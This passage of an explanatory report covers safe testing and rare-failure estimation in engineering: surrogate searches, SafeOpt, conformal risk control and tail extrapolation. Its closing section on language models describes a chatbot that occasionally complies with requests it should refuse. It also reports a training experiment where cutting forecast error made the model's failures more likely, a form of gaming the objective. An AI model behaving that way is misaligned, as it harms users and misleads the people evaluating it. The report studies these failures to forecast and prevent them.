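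Adaptive strategies needed far fewer runs than subset simulation or importance sampling without a surrogate, and more than half of them were also more accurate. A surrogate is fast enough to evaluate hundreds of thousands of times, which removes most of the random error in the estimate. In a separate competition, Moustapha and colleagues applied their recommended approach without tailoring it to the problems, and it was the most efficient entry on 24 of the 27 problems.

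Their accuracy standard is fairly loose for safety work. When they ranked strategies by the number of runs, they accepted errors of up to 5% in the reliability index $\beta$, defined by $P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$. For a failure probability of one in 1,000, an index that is 5% too high gives an estimate of about 0.6 in 1,000. For the rarest failure in the benchmark, a 5% error changes the probability by a factor of almost four.

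The benchmark also does not show how much a better acquisition function could help, because Moustapha and colleagues compared only scores based on uncertainty near the boundary. None of these scores accounted for how likely the conditions are or how severe a failure would be.

### How an adaptive search can miss a hazard

An acquisition function can only direct runs to regions where the surrogate's predictions have high uncertainty. If the surrogate's predictions for a region are wrong but have low uncertainty, the search may never sample there.

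Far from any data, a Gaussian process predicts the mean it was given at the start. Suppose that this mean is 4, with a standard deviation of 1. An unexplored region then has a $U$ of 4 and an apparent misclassification probability of 0.003%, so the method gives no reason to test it. This can easily happen if engineers set the starting mean to the average of the first few runs and the system survived all of them. Agrell and Dahl instead assume failure until there is evidence of safety. In the problem with four failure directions, they started from a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1. An unexplored region then has a $U$ of 1, so the method tests it early. This requires some extra runs and makes the estimated failure probability too high at first.

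Separate failure regions can also make the algorithm that estimates the failure probability fail. One of the hardest problems in the benchmark has four such regions and a total failure probability of about 8 in 10 million. The benchmark's version of importance sampling concentrates on the conditions where failure is most likely, so it finds one region and misses the others. Random sampling is no better, because even 10 million samples contain only about eight failures. Moustapha and colleagues found that when a method failed in their benchmark, the main cause was the estimation algorithm and never the surrogate. However, 18 of the 20 problems were simple formulas, and a detailed simulation may contain sudden jumps that are harder for a surrogate to learn.

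With many inputs, each run reveals little about the rest of the input space. Moustapha and colleagues observed that the standard deviation of a Gaussian process then hardly falls as runs accumulate. They recommend polynomial surrogates instead for problems with 20 to 100 inputs, but they did not test problems with hundreds. If engineers know the system's structure, splitting it into parts with few inputs, as Agrell and Dahl did, is often better.

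The surrogate may also accurately reproduce a simulation that is wrong, and then more simulations only make the wrong answer more precise. This is why the pipeline example includes laboratory tests, which measure the ratio between the real and simulated burst pressures. But Agrell and Dahl assume for simplicity that this ratio is the same for every pipe and defect. If the simulations are accurate for shallow corrosion but overestimate the burst pressure for deep corrosion, tests on shallow defects will not reveal the error.

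Finally, the procedure can stop too soon. A common rule is to stop when the estimate has barely changed over several rounds, but an estimate can be stable because the search has found one failure region and missed another. Moustapha and colleagues report that this rule is prone to stopping early, especially if the initial surrogate is very inaccurate. A stricter rule calculates the failure probability twice, once with every prediction shifted up by two standard deviations and once with every prediction shifted down by the same amount, and stops when the two results nearly agree. This rule is more accurate, but it still relies on the surrogate's own standard deviations.

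Engineers can check for such errors by reserving some runs for inputs that the acquisition function would never choose. Agrell and colleagues recommend a similar balance, with most runs near the failure boundary and the rest spread sparsely over the whole range of operation. If one of the sparse runs fails where the surrogate gave survival a high probability, engineers can't yet trust the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability.

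## How can one explore when the experiment itself may cause harm?

An adaptive search moves towards the failure boundary because runs there are the most informative. In a physical test, those runs are also the most likely to break something. Even a search designed to avoid failures moves towards the edge of the known safe region. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains that the safe tests that could most enlarge this region are also the most uncertain, and lie near its boundary. Engineers can limit the danger by testing only settings that earlier results show to be safe with high probability, and working outwards from there. This protects them only if they have correctly assumed how quickly conditions can worsen between one setting and the next.

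### What a failed test costs

When a car hits a wall in a simulation, only computing time is lost. In *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021) distinguish feasibility constraints from safety constraints. A setting that violates a feasibility constraint is useless in practice, but trying it has no serious consequences. Trying a setting that violates a safety constraint can wreck the equipment or kill someone.

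A project may have a budget of failures that allows many failed simulations, a few broken test pieces and no injuries. Failed physical tests can also be less informative than successful ones. If the damage prevents a measurement, the engineers learn that the system exceeded its limit, but not by how much.

### How SafeOpt works

The best-known method for a budget of zero is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed to find the best setting of a system without ever trying one whose performance is below a threshold $h$. It works as follows:

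1. Start with at least one setting that is known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far, and calculate a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ on the performance at each setting. The bounds lie $\beta$ standard deviations on either side of the mean prediction.
3. Certify a new setting $x'$ as safe if there is an already certified setting $x$ for which

$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$$

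where $d(x, x')$ is the distance between the settings and $L$ is the steepest slope that the performance can have.

4. Among the certified settings, find those that may be the best and those that may enlarge the certified set. A setting may be the best if its upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound. It may enlarge the set if a result at its upper bound would certify a new setting.
5. Test whichever of these settings has the widest gap between its bounds, and go back to step 2.

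Suppose a controller is known to be safe at a setting of 10, where its performance is at least 1 above the threshold. If this safety margin can change by at most 0.5 per unit of the setting, it can't fall below zero within a distance of 1/0.5 = 2. SafeOpt therefore certifies every setting from 8 to 12 as safe. The table shows bounds on the margin at three of them.

| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | May be the best? | Range that the upper bound would certify |
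|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8 | No | 6.4 to 9.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | Yes | 7.6 to 12.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 1.6 | Yes | 8.8 to 15.2 |

SafeOpt tests 12, where the gap is widest. If the result raises the lower bound there to 0.6, the certified set grows to 13.2.

The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks. Suppose the margin really falls by only 0.25 per unit, so the system fails beyond 14. Even with perfect measurements, SafeOpt can certify settings only up to 12 at first, then 13, then 13.5. Each test at the edge halves the remaining distance, so the search gets close to the boundary without crossing it.

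Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ SafeOpt never tests an unsafe setting and gets as close as desired to the best setting it can safely reach. The designer chooses $\delta$, which applies to the whole search. Like other limits on how often failures occur, the guarantee doesn't limit how bad a violation would be, so engineers need to set the threshold well above the point of serious damage.

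It is important to test settings that may enlarge the certified set, even if they perform poorly. Sui and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that always tested the certified setting with the highest upper bound. It was about as safe in their simulations, but it sometimes got stuck because it did not test poor settings at the edge of the set that would have led to better ones.

Learning how a system behaves everywhere does not require searching for its best setting. *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Schreiter, 2015) uses one model to separate safe from unsafe regions and chooses informative tests within the safe ones. The paper gives an upper bound on the method's probability of failure and demonstrates the method on a simple control task, balancing a pendulum.

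### Spinal cords, quadrotors and particle accelerators

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on existing recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries, so a bad choice could not hurt an animal. Electrical stimulation can help restore movement, but a bad choice of electrodes is often painful and can set back rehabilitation. The data covered 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable configurations, while a standard search without the safety rule soon chose configurations below the threshold. In a similar test on film ratings, SafeOpt very occasionally recommended a film below the threshold.

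*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to a small aircraft with four rotors. The search starts from controller parameters known to be safe, and new parameters count as safe if the controller's performance stays above a minimum. This is one of the best-known uses of SafeOpt on a physical machine, and later work cites it as a success.

In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) tuned two accelerators in Switzerland, adjusting up to 16 parameters subject to 224 constraints. One of the accelerators produces a 1.3-megawatt proton beam, and stray particles can damage the machine.

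SafeOpt normally checks every point on a grid, which is impossible with 16 parameters. Kirschner and colleagues instead alternated between a search in a small region around the best setting so far and a search along a single line from there. They also limited the size of each step, because the systems that stabilise the beam may not keep up with an abrupt change.

Noisy measurements required an extra margin because the Gaussian process predicts only the average of each constrained quantity. If the average is 0.1 below its limit and individual readings have a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of readings will exceed the limit. Keeping the average 0.23 below the limit reduces this to about 1%.

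Kirschner and colleagues describe the results on both machines as promising. Accelerators are a fairly safe place to try the method, because they have an independent protection system, which a patient or an aircraft may lack, that stops the beam when losses get too high. A wrong prediction would therefore usually just waste time, although it could cause damage.

### Why most implementations have no guarantee

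SafeOpt's proof requires the bounds to contain the true performance at every setting and in every round. The original formula for $\beta$ ensures this by making the bounds very wide. With ten tests, $\delta$ = 1% and a value of 1 for the term that measures how much can be learned from the tests, the bounds are more than 300 standard deviations from the mean. A search with such wide bounds would hardly ever leave its starting point.

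Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation they know of has replaced the formula with a rule of thumb. The quadrotor study used 2 standard deviations, and others used 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that this has worked in practice, but it voids the guarantee. If the model is right, a range of 2 standard deviations either side of the prediction contains the true value about 95% of the time at a single setting, which is much weaker than containing it at every setting throughout the search.

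To see how much this matters, they generated 100 smooth random functions and 10,000 noisy data sets for each. The true function went outside the bounds of 2 standard deviations somewhere in 27% of cases on average. Going outside the bounds doesn't always lead to an unsafe test, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function, for 20 rounds each time.

They compared the rule of thumb with a more recent formula for $\beta$, which is rigorous but much less cautious than the original. It requires a bound $B$ on how large and uneven the true function can be. The correct value in these experiments was 10. The last row of the table shows their own alternative, LoSBO. Final performance is 100% if the search finds the best setting and 0% if it finds one that only just meets the threshold.

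| Method | Runs that never started | Runs with an unsafe test | Unsafe runs on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, $B$ too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, $B$ correct (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula, $B$ too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

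The formula prevented unsafe tests when $B$ was correct, but nearly a third of the runs never started. Doubling $B$ as a precaution stopped more than two-thirds of the runs. Mathematicians understand $B$ well, but Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) found no way to derive it from what engineers usually know about a machine. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, they conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of a SafeOpt-type method that relies on $B$.

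An average failure rate can also mislead. The rule of thumb led to an unsafe test in about 4% of all runs, but in more than a quarter of the runs on one of the functions. An engineer has only one machine and can't tell in advance which kind of function describes it.

### Relying on the slope alone

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It certifies a setting $x'$ if a measurement $y$ at an earlier setting $x$ satisfies

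$$y - E - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$$

where $E$ is the largest possible measurement error. With a threshold of 0, a measurement of 1.2, an error of at most 0.2 and a slope of at most 0.5, the certified distance is again 2. The Gaussian process only determines which certified setting to test next, so a badly chosen model can make the search slower but not less safe. If $L$ and $E$ are right, LoSBO never tests an unsafe setting.

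Control engineers are used to working with limits on slopes and errors, which makes these assumptions easier to check than a value for $B$. But the experiment gave LoSBO a great advantage, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated the steepest slope from the true functions and added 10%, which nobody can do for an unknown system. Engineers can't simply measure the slope first, because those measurements would also have to be safe.

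If the margin can fall by 0.8 per unit of distance instead of the assumed 0.5, a margin of 1 may disappear after a distance of 1.25, but LoSBO would still certify points up to a distance of 2 as safe. Some systems may have no useful limit on how fast the margin can fall. When a tyre loses its grip or a column buckles, a tiny change in conditions can turn a comfortable margin into a failure.

By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises the usual way of using such regularity assumptions because it adds another critical parameter, and proposes choosing safe tests directly from the Gaussian process. Engineers then no longer have to specify a slope, but safety depends on the Gaussian process again. The better approach depends on what the engineers know; if they have a reliable physical limit on the rate of change, LoSBO seems easier to justify.

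Measurement error can also make a safe test look unsafe. If the true performance is just above the threshold, the reading may fall below it and trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. Fiedler and colleagues suggest doubling $E$ to prevent these false alarms, though this makes the certified set smaller.

### What a safe search can't find

These methods need a safe starting point. An existing controller or an established treatment can provide one, but a completely new design may not have one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends the guarantees to different kinds of measurement error, and *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) derives new bounds and proves safety for each round. Both still require a known set of safe parameters to start from.

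In medicine, "safe" often means no worse than the standard treatment. That is hard to verify, because nobody can observe how a patient on the new treatment would have done on the old one. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, estimate this missing outcome with conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the width of an interval. They use the intervals to keep the rate of violations at or below a level the user chooses. This guarantee is weaker than SafeOpt's. A violation rate of 5% allows about five violations in 100 trials, whereas SafeOpt with $\delta$ = 5% guarantees a 95% chance of none.

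A second limit is that a safe search can't cross an unsafe region. Suppose a controller is safe at settings from 8 to 14, unsafe from 14 to 17, and safe again from 17 to 25, with the best performance at 20. A safe search that starts at 10 will never reach 20. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several constraints, proves that the search eventually covers everything it can safely reach. Sui and colleagues point out that no method with the same information can go further, so the only remedy is a second safe starting point.

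Avoiding danger also leaves gaps in the data. Schulz, Huys and colleagues (2016), in *Better safe than sorry*, asked 61 people to find high values of an unknown function in ten tries. A round ended at once if a value fell below a threshold. Participants preferred options that were probably safe and might be the best, but whether an option could enlarge the safe set had almost no effect on their choices. In a second experiment with two inputs, they again stayed close to the starting point. If industrial plant operators behave the same way, the plant's records will contain little information about untried settings that may be safe.

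SafeOpt deliberately explores these settings but still avoids failures. If engineers train a model to predict danger on its results, the training data will contain few or no dangerous cases. Severity weights and CVaR can't make up for the missing cases.

Finally, a safe setting may not stay safe. Kirschner and colleagues note that accelerators drift over time, so operators have to keep tuning them. Wear can also reduce a machine's safety margin, so engineers may have to recertify settings after a while.

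### Penalising risk without forbidding anything

Risk-averse Bayesian optimisation looks for a final setting that will perform reliably. It doesn't exclude any tests during the search, whereas SafeOpt limits the harm they do.

Makarova, Usmanova and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-averse Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization*, maximise

$$f(x) - \alpha\,\rho^2(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the average performance, $\rho^2(x)$ is the variance from one run to the next, and $\alpha$ here sets the penalty for variance rather than the level of a CVaR. Suppose one setting has an average of 10 and a variance of 4, and another has an average of 9 and a variance of 1. With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the second is better, with a score of 8.5 against 8.

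Estimating the variance requires repeated runs at the same setting. If the results are normally distributed, nine runs give a variance estimate with a standard error of 50%, and reducing this to 10% takes about 200 runs. The method shares information between similar settings, so it needs fewer repetitions at each one. *Efficient Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimization for Risk-Aware AutoRL* (2026) also adjusts the number of repetitions to how uncertain the estimates are, because a run that trains a reinforcement-learning system takes a lot of computation.

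The method of Makarova and colleagues differs most clearly from SafeOpt in how it chooses the next test. It combines the upper bound on the average with the lower bound on the variance. If the variance at an untried setting could be anywhere between 0 and 20, the method scores the setting as if it were 0, and so is more likely to test it. SafeOpt makes the pessimistic assumption instead and does not test the setting. Optimism is an efficient way to discover that a setting is unreliable, provided that a bad result does no lasting damage.

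Variance also penalises unusually good results. Cakmak, Astudillo and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization of Risk Measures*, instead optimise the value at risk or CVaR of $F(x, W)$, where $x$ is the design and $W$ is a random condition that the designer can't control in operation. For an offshore platform, $x$ might be the height of the deck and $W$ the height of the waves. The method fits a Gaussian process to $F$ itself and derives the risk measure from it. Each run therefore also informs the estimates for other designs and waves, so far fewer runs are needed. This suits simulation, where engineers can choose the waves. At sea they would have to wait for a storm, and a design failure would be a disaster.

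### Moving from simulation to physical tests

Engineers can combine the two approaches by searching freely in simulation and cautiously on the real system. The simulated search can include failures and use CVaR to find a promising design. Engineers can also use it to choose where to start the physical tests and to find safe regions that a cautious search could never reach from that starting point. Fiedler and colleagues add that a high-fidelity simulation can provide the limit on the slope.

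This makes the safety of the physical tests depend on the simulation. Kirschner and colleagues tuned their accelerators on the real machines because simulations are typically too inaccurate for tuning in advance. A simulation with an acceptable average error can still be dangerous if it underestimates how quickly the safety margin shrinks near the boundary.

Suppose a simulation predicts margins of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 at settings 10, 11 and 12. The predicted margin falls by 0.2 per unit, and the engineers double that rate to 0.4 for safety. If they confirm the margin of 1.0 at setting 10, they can certify every setting up to 12.5. But if the real margin falls by 0.5 per unit, the system fails beyond 12, and a test at 12.5 would cause the damage they were trying to avoid.

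A test at 11 would have revealed the error, because the measured margin would be 0.5 instead of 0.8. The engineers could then double the measured slope to 1.0 and certify settings only up to 11.5. It therefore seems wise to take smaller steps than the simulation allows, compare each result with the simulation's prediction, and stop when they disagree. This works for errors that grow gradually, but it gives no warning of a sudden failure that the simulation leaves out.

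Where such failures are possible, engineers can make a failed test less harmful. Luo and colleagues used a dummy pedestrian, a closed track and a safety driver, so their driving model could fail without hurting anyone. In Agrell and Dahl's pipeline example, the laboratory tests burst a pipe on purpose. Once engineers can contain a failure, they can again choose tests close to the failure boundary and count the broken equipment as a cost.

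## How can a lower risk of serious error be demonstrated?

Training with severity weights or CVaR can make serious errors rarer, but a low value of the training objective is no evidence that it has done so. Engineers need to test the model on new cases, and they need very many if failures are rare. They can use fewer cases if they test dangerous conditions more often or extrapolate from near-failures, but both methods depend on assumptions that the tests can't fully check.

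### Why a low objective proves little

Training computes the objective on the same cases it uses to fit the model. A network can fit all of them perfectly and still often get new cases of a rare kind wrong, as Sagawa and colleagues' bird classifier did.

Separate test data solve this problem only if engineers don't also use them to choose the model. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of an alarm, all of which miss 5% of dangers, and tests each on its own 100 dangerous cases. The chance that at least one version misses two or fewer is 92%. If the team picks that version and reports its score, the reported miss rate will be at most 2%, less than half the true rate. The team needs to test the chosen version on new data to get an unbiased estimate.

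Showing that one training method performs better than another doesn't establish how often a model will make serious errors in use either. The aircraft results of Corso and colleagues help a designer choose a training method, but they come only from encounters that were heading for a near mid-air collision, so they don't measure the collision rate for ordinary flights.

### Counting failures that have not happened

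Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent test. The probability of $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Engineers therefore need about 30,000 tests without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. If one test fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of tests, and they need about 47,000 tests in total. Even a much better system can fail the demonstration, because a system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 tests.

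The tests also have to be independent. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 30,000 in less than 17 minutes, but they all show much the same weather and traffic.

A test can miss failures that will occur many times in heavy use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot for which one prompt in 100 million is likely to make it comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in service would include about a hundred. A test of a million prompts with no failures would support only an upper limit of 3 in a million on the failure rate, which would allow up to 30,000 failures in ten billion prompts.

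Estimating CVaR at $\alpha = 0.999$, the average loss over the worst 0.1% of cases, is at least as hard. With 10,000 test cases, the estimate is the average of the ten largest losses. Suppose one case in 20,000 is a disaster with a loss of 10,000, and every other case has a loss of 1. Disasters then make up 5% of the tail, and the true CVaR is about 501. But 61% of test sets with 10,000 cases contain no disaster and give an estimate of 1, while those with one disaster give an estimate of about 1,001. No test set of this size gives an estimate near the true value. Engineers need about 60,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

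### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur in operation, then giving each result a smaller weight to compensate. If conditions $x$ have probability $p(x)$ in operation and $q(x)$ in testing, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P}_f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F_i$$

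where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. Suppose a car meets thick fog on one drive in 1,000, but half of 1,000 tests take place in fog.

| | Fog | Clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Share of operation | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Tests | 500 | 500 |
| Weight of each result | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Failures | 50 | 0 |
| Contribution to the estimated failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 0 |

The estimate of 1 in 10,000 has a standard error of about 14%. Random testing would need over 500,000 drives to be that precise.

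This precision is misleading, however, because it depends on the assumption that the car never fails in clear weather. The 500 failure-free tests in clear weather support only an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate there, which is 60 times the estimated total rate. A single failure in those tests would have raised the estimate from 1 in 10,000 to about 21 in 10,000. Importance sampling works well only when engineers already know where the failures are. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during evaluation.

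Without the weights, the failure rate in this example would appear to be 5%, or 500 times too high. Tests that an acquisition function picks near the failure boundary also make the average failure rate too high, but this bias is harder to correct. The function picks the highest-scoring candidate each time, so there is usually no known probability $q(x)$ to divide by, and many conditions have no chance of selection. A search that avoids failures, such as SafeOpt, makes the system look too safe instead.

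Engineers can still use adaptive tests to fit a surrogate and find the dangerous regions. They can then draw new tests at random from a distribution that favours those regions but gives every condition some chance of being tested. Because they know the probability of drawing each new test, they can weight the results correctly.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control adjusts a finished model so that its expected loss on the next case stays below a chosen limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any model whose output passes through an adjustable setting, such as an alarm threshold $\lambda$. Engineers set aside $n$ calibration cases that they did not use for training and calculate the loss $L_i(\lambda)$ of each at every threshold. If no loss can exceed $B$ and the limit is $r$, they choose the highest threshold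 for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le r$$

Suppose there are 999 calibration cases, the losses lie between 0 and 1, and the limit is 0.01. The sum of the calibration losses, plus 1, must then be at most 10, so the observed average must be at most 9/999, or about 0.009. If the loss is 1 for a missed danger and 0 otherwise, the system may miss at most nine dangers in the calibration set.

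The extra 1 stands for the next case, whose loss is still unknown. If all 1,000 cases come from the same source, each was equally likely to come last. A threshold that keeps their average loss at or below 0.01 therefore also keeps the expected loss of the last case at or below 0.01. Assuming the worst possible loss for that case makes the chosen threshold at least as cautious as one based on all 1,000 losses. The proof needs no assumption about the model's quality or the shape of the loss distribution, but a bad model gets a threshold that raises many false alarms.

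Even with no losses, a limit of 0.01 requires 99 calibration cases and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999. The second figure is about a third of the 30,000 clean tests calculated earlier because the guarantee is weaker. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expected loss is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. Some calibration sets will produce a threshold that is too lenient, and others one that is too strict.

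Angelopoulos and colleagues' results show this variation. They calibrated a model that marks polyps in images of the gut so that it would miss at most 10% of polyp pixels on average. Over 1,000 random splits into 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, partly because of chance in the test images. Other methods guarantee with high probability that each calibrated system meets the limit, but they usually require more cautious settings.

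The rule also requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss of any case. A loss that counts only missed dangers meets this condition, but one that includes false alarms does not, because lowering the threshold causes more of them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when this condition fails, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit is set. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) provides guarantees for such losses if the calibration procedure is stable enough. A simpler solution is to limit only the missed dangers and report the false alarms separately.

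### What happens when conditions change

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes this informally as a distribution that stays the same across environments and over time. Tests chosen by an adaptive search are not exchangeable with cases from ordinary operation, so engineers can't use them for this kind of calibration.

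*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much a change in conditions can weaken the guarantee. It measures the change by the total variation distance, the largest difference in any event's probability between two distributions. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss can't rise by more than this distance. A system calibrated to a limit of 0.01 could have an expected loss of almost 0.06 if 5% of operation moved to conditions absent from the calibration data and the system failed every time in those conditions.

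When conditions drift gradually, recent calibration cases are more relevant than old ones. In one experiment, Farinhas and colleagues gave each case 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one. This weighting lessens the influence of drift but also reduces the effective amount of data. The weights of 999 cases would add up to just under 99, so even a perfect record would not quite support a limit of 0.01.

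If engineers know how conditions have changed, they can reweight the calibration cases, as in importance sampling. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), very large weights may require more calibration cases, and capping the weights generally biases the estimate. When the change is unknown, most guarantees either hold only as the amount of data grows without limit or allow some deviation from the target, according to *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025).

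### Training through the calibration step

A threshold set after training can cause a great many false alarms. If meeting the limit requires detecting polyp pixels that the model scores at only 0.02, the threshold has to be 0.02, and every healthy pixel with a higher score becomes a false alarm. Training the model to give those polyp pixels higher scores would allow a higher threshold.

*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson and colleagues, 2025) includes calibration in the training. It splits each training batch in half, calculates the threshold on the first half, and measures the cost, such as the number of false alarms, at that threshold on the second half. The model's parameters affect this cost both directly and through the threshold, and the gradient includes both effects. After training, a fresh calibration set determines the final threshold, so the guarantee doesn't depend on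 how well the training worked.

The method can also limit CVaR. Yeh and colleagues replace each loss $L$ with

$$t + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\max(0,\ L - t)$$

where $t$ is a number chosen without using the calibration data. This is the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. Its average is never below CVaR, so keeping the average below the limit keeps CVaR below it too.

This doesn't remove the shortage of tail data. At $\alpha = 0.999$, the formula multiplies every loss above $t$ by 1,000, including the worst-case loss assumed for the next case. If that loss is 1 at every threshold, 999 calibration cases with no losses support only a CVaR limit of 1, which CVaR couldn't exceed anyway. Supporting a limit of 0.1 would take at least 9,999 cases.

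Yeh and colleagues tested conformal risk training on polyp images, with limits of 1%, 5% and 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. All the methods they compared met the limits on average. With ordinary training followed by calibration, the false-positive rate reached 80% at the strictest limit. Conformal risk training reduced false positives by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit.

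Their other test simulated a battery whose operator predicts electricity prices and plans a day of charging and discharging. The adjustable setting scales down the whole plan to reduce possible losses. Conformal risk training improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibration after training, at every CVaR level from 0.9 to 0.99 and every limit they tried. Training the price predictor directly on the operator's objective and then calibrating did not improve the result.

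The guarantee for the battery depends on a maximum loss that Yeh and colleagues took from the training and validation data. An unprecedented price spike could cause a larger loss, and a limit on tail losses should cover exactly such events. In a safety-critical system, engineers would need a physical reason to believe that the loss can't exceed the assumed maximum.

### Extrapolating the shape of the tail

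Extreme value theory offers another way to deal with a shortage of tail data. It uses moderately large losses, which are more common, to estimate how often much larger ones occur. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, with a larger $\xi$ meaning a heavier tail. CVaR then follows from the formula

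$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{s^{\xi} - 1}{\xi}\right], \qquad s = \frac{P(L > u)}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose 500 of 10,000 losses exceed 10, by an average of 2. An ordinary estimate of CVaR at $\alpha = 0.999$ would use only the ten largest losses, but an estimate that fits a distribution to the tail uses all 500. With the same average excess of 2, this estimate is about 31 if the shape parameter $\xi$ is 0.4 and about 20 if $\xi$ is close to zero. A small error in $\xi$ therefore makes a large difference to the estimate.

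In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) use this CVaR estimate as a training objective for neural networks. At each training step, they simulate losses, choose the threshold $u$ with statistical tests of fit, and adjust the network to reduce the estimated CVaR. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, they use the ordinary CVaR estimate.

The method was tested on a simulated financial problem in which a network trades shares over 63 days to offset losses on an option it has sold. Rare jumps in the share price can make these losses very large. One network was trained on the ordinary estimate of CVaR at $\alpha = 0.999$ and another on the extreme-value estimate. Both were then tested on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 paths whose option payoffs were in the top 0.1%.

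| Loss after trading | Ordinary CVaR | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Ordinary paths, 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 |
| Extreme paths, mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths, 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths, largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The advantage on extreme paths persisted when Pérez Mendoza and Godin varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000, but they caution that the advantage doesn't imply an equal reduction in risk under ordinary market conditions. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the extreme-value estimate made early training faster and more stable, but both methods ended with a similar CVaR, the quantity they were meant to minimise, on validation data.

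The fitting method also can't produce a shape parameter above 0.5, so it would underestimate the danger of a heavier tail. The method further assumes that the largest losses continue the pattern of the moderately large ones. But small pressure rises in a vessel may follow a smooth distribution that doesn't predict what happens once the wall cracks.

### Making the worst failures predictable

In 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a related method for forecasting the worst failures of language models. They score every test input by how close the model came to failing. They plot the highest scores against the logarithm of their rarity, fit a straight line and extend it. If one input in 100 scores above 4 and one in 1,000 scores above 6, the line predicts that one in a million will score above 12.

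This forecast can be far too low if the test set is missing a rare type of input. Schwarzer and Niekum tried it on real prompts marked as toxic, scoring the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested.

One approach therefore trains the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. Each training step randomly divides a large collection of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecasts the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. Without a safeguard, this training can reduce the error by making the model more dangerous. In one experiment, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. To prevent this, the main method blocks upward adjustments to any input's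 score.

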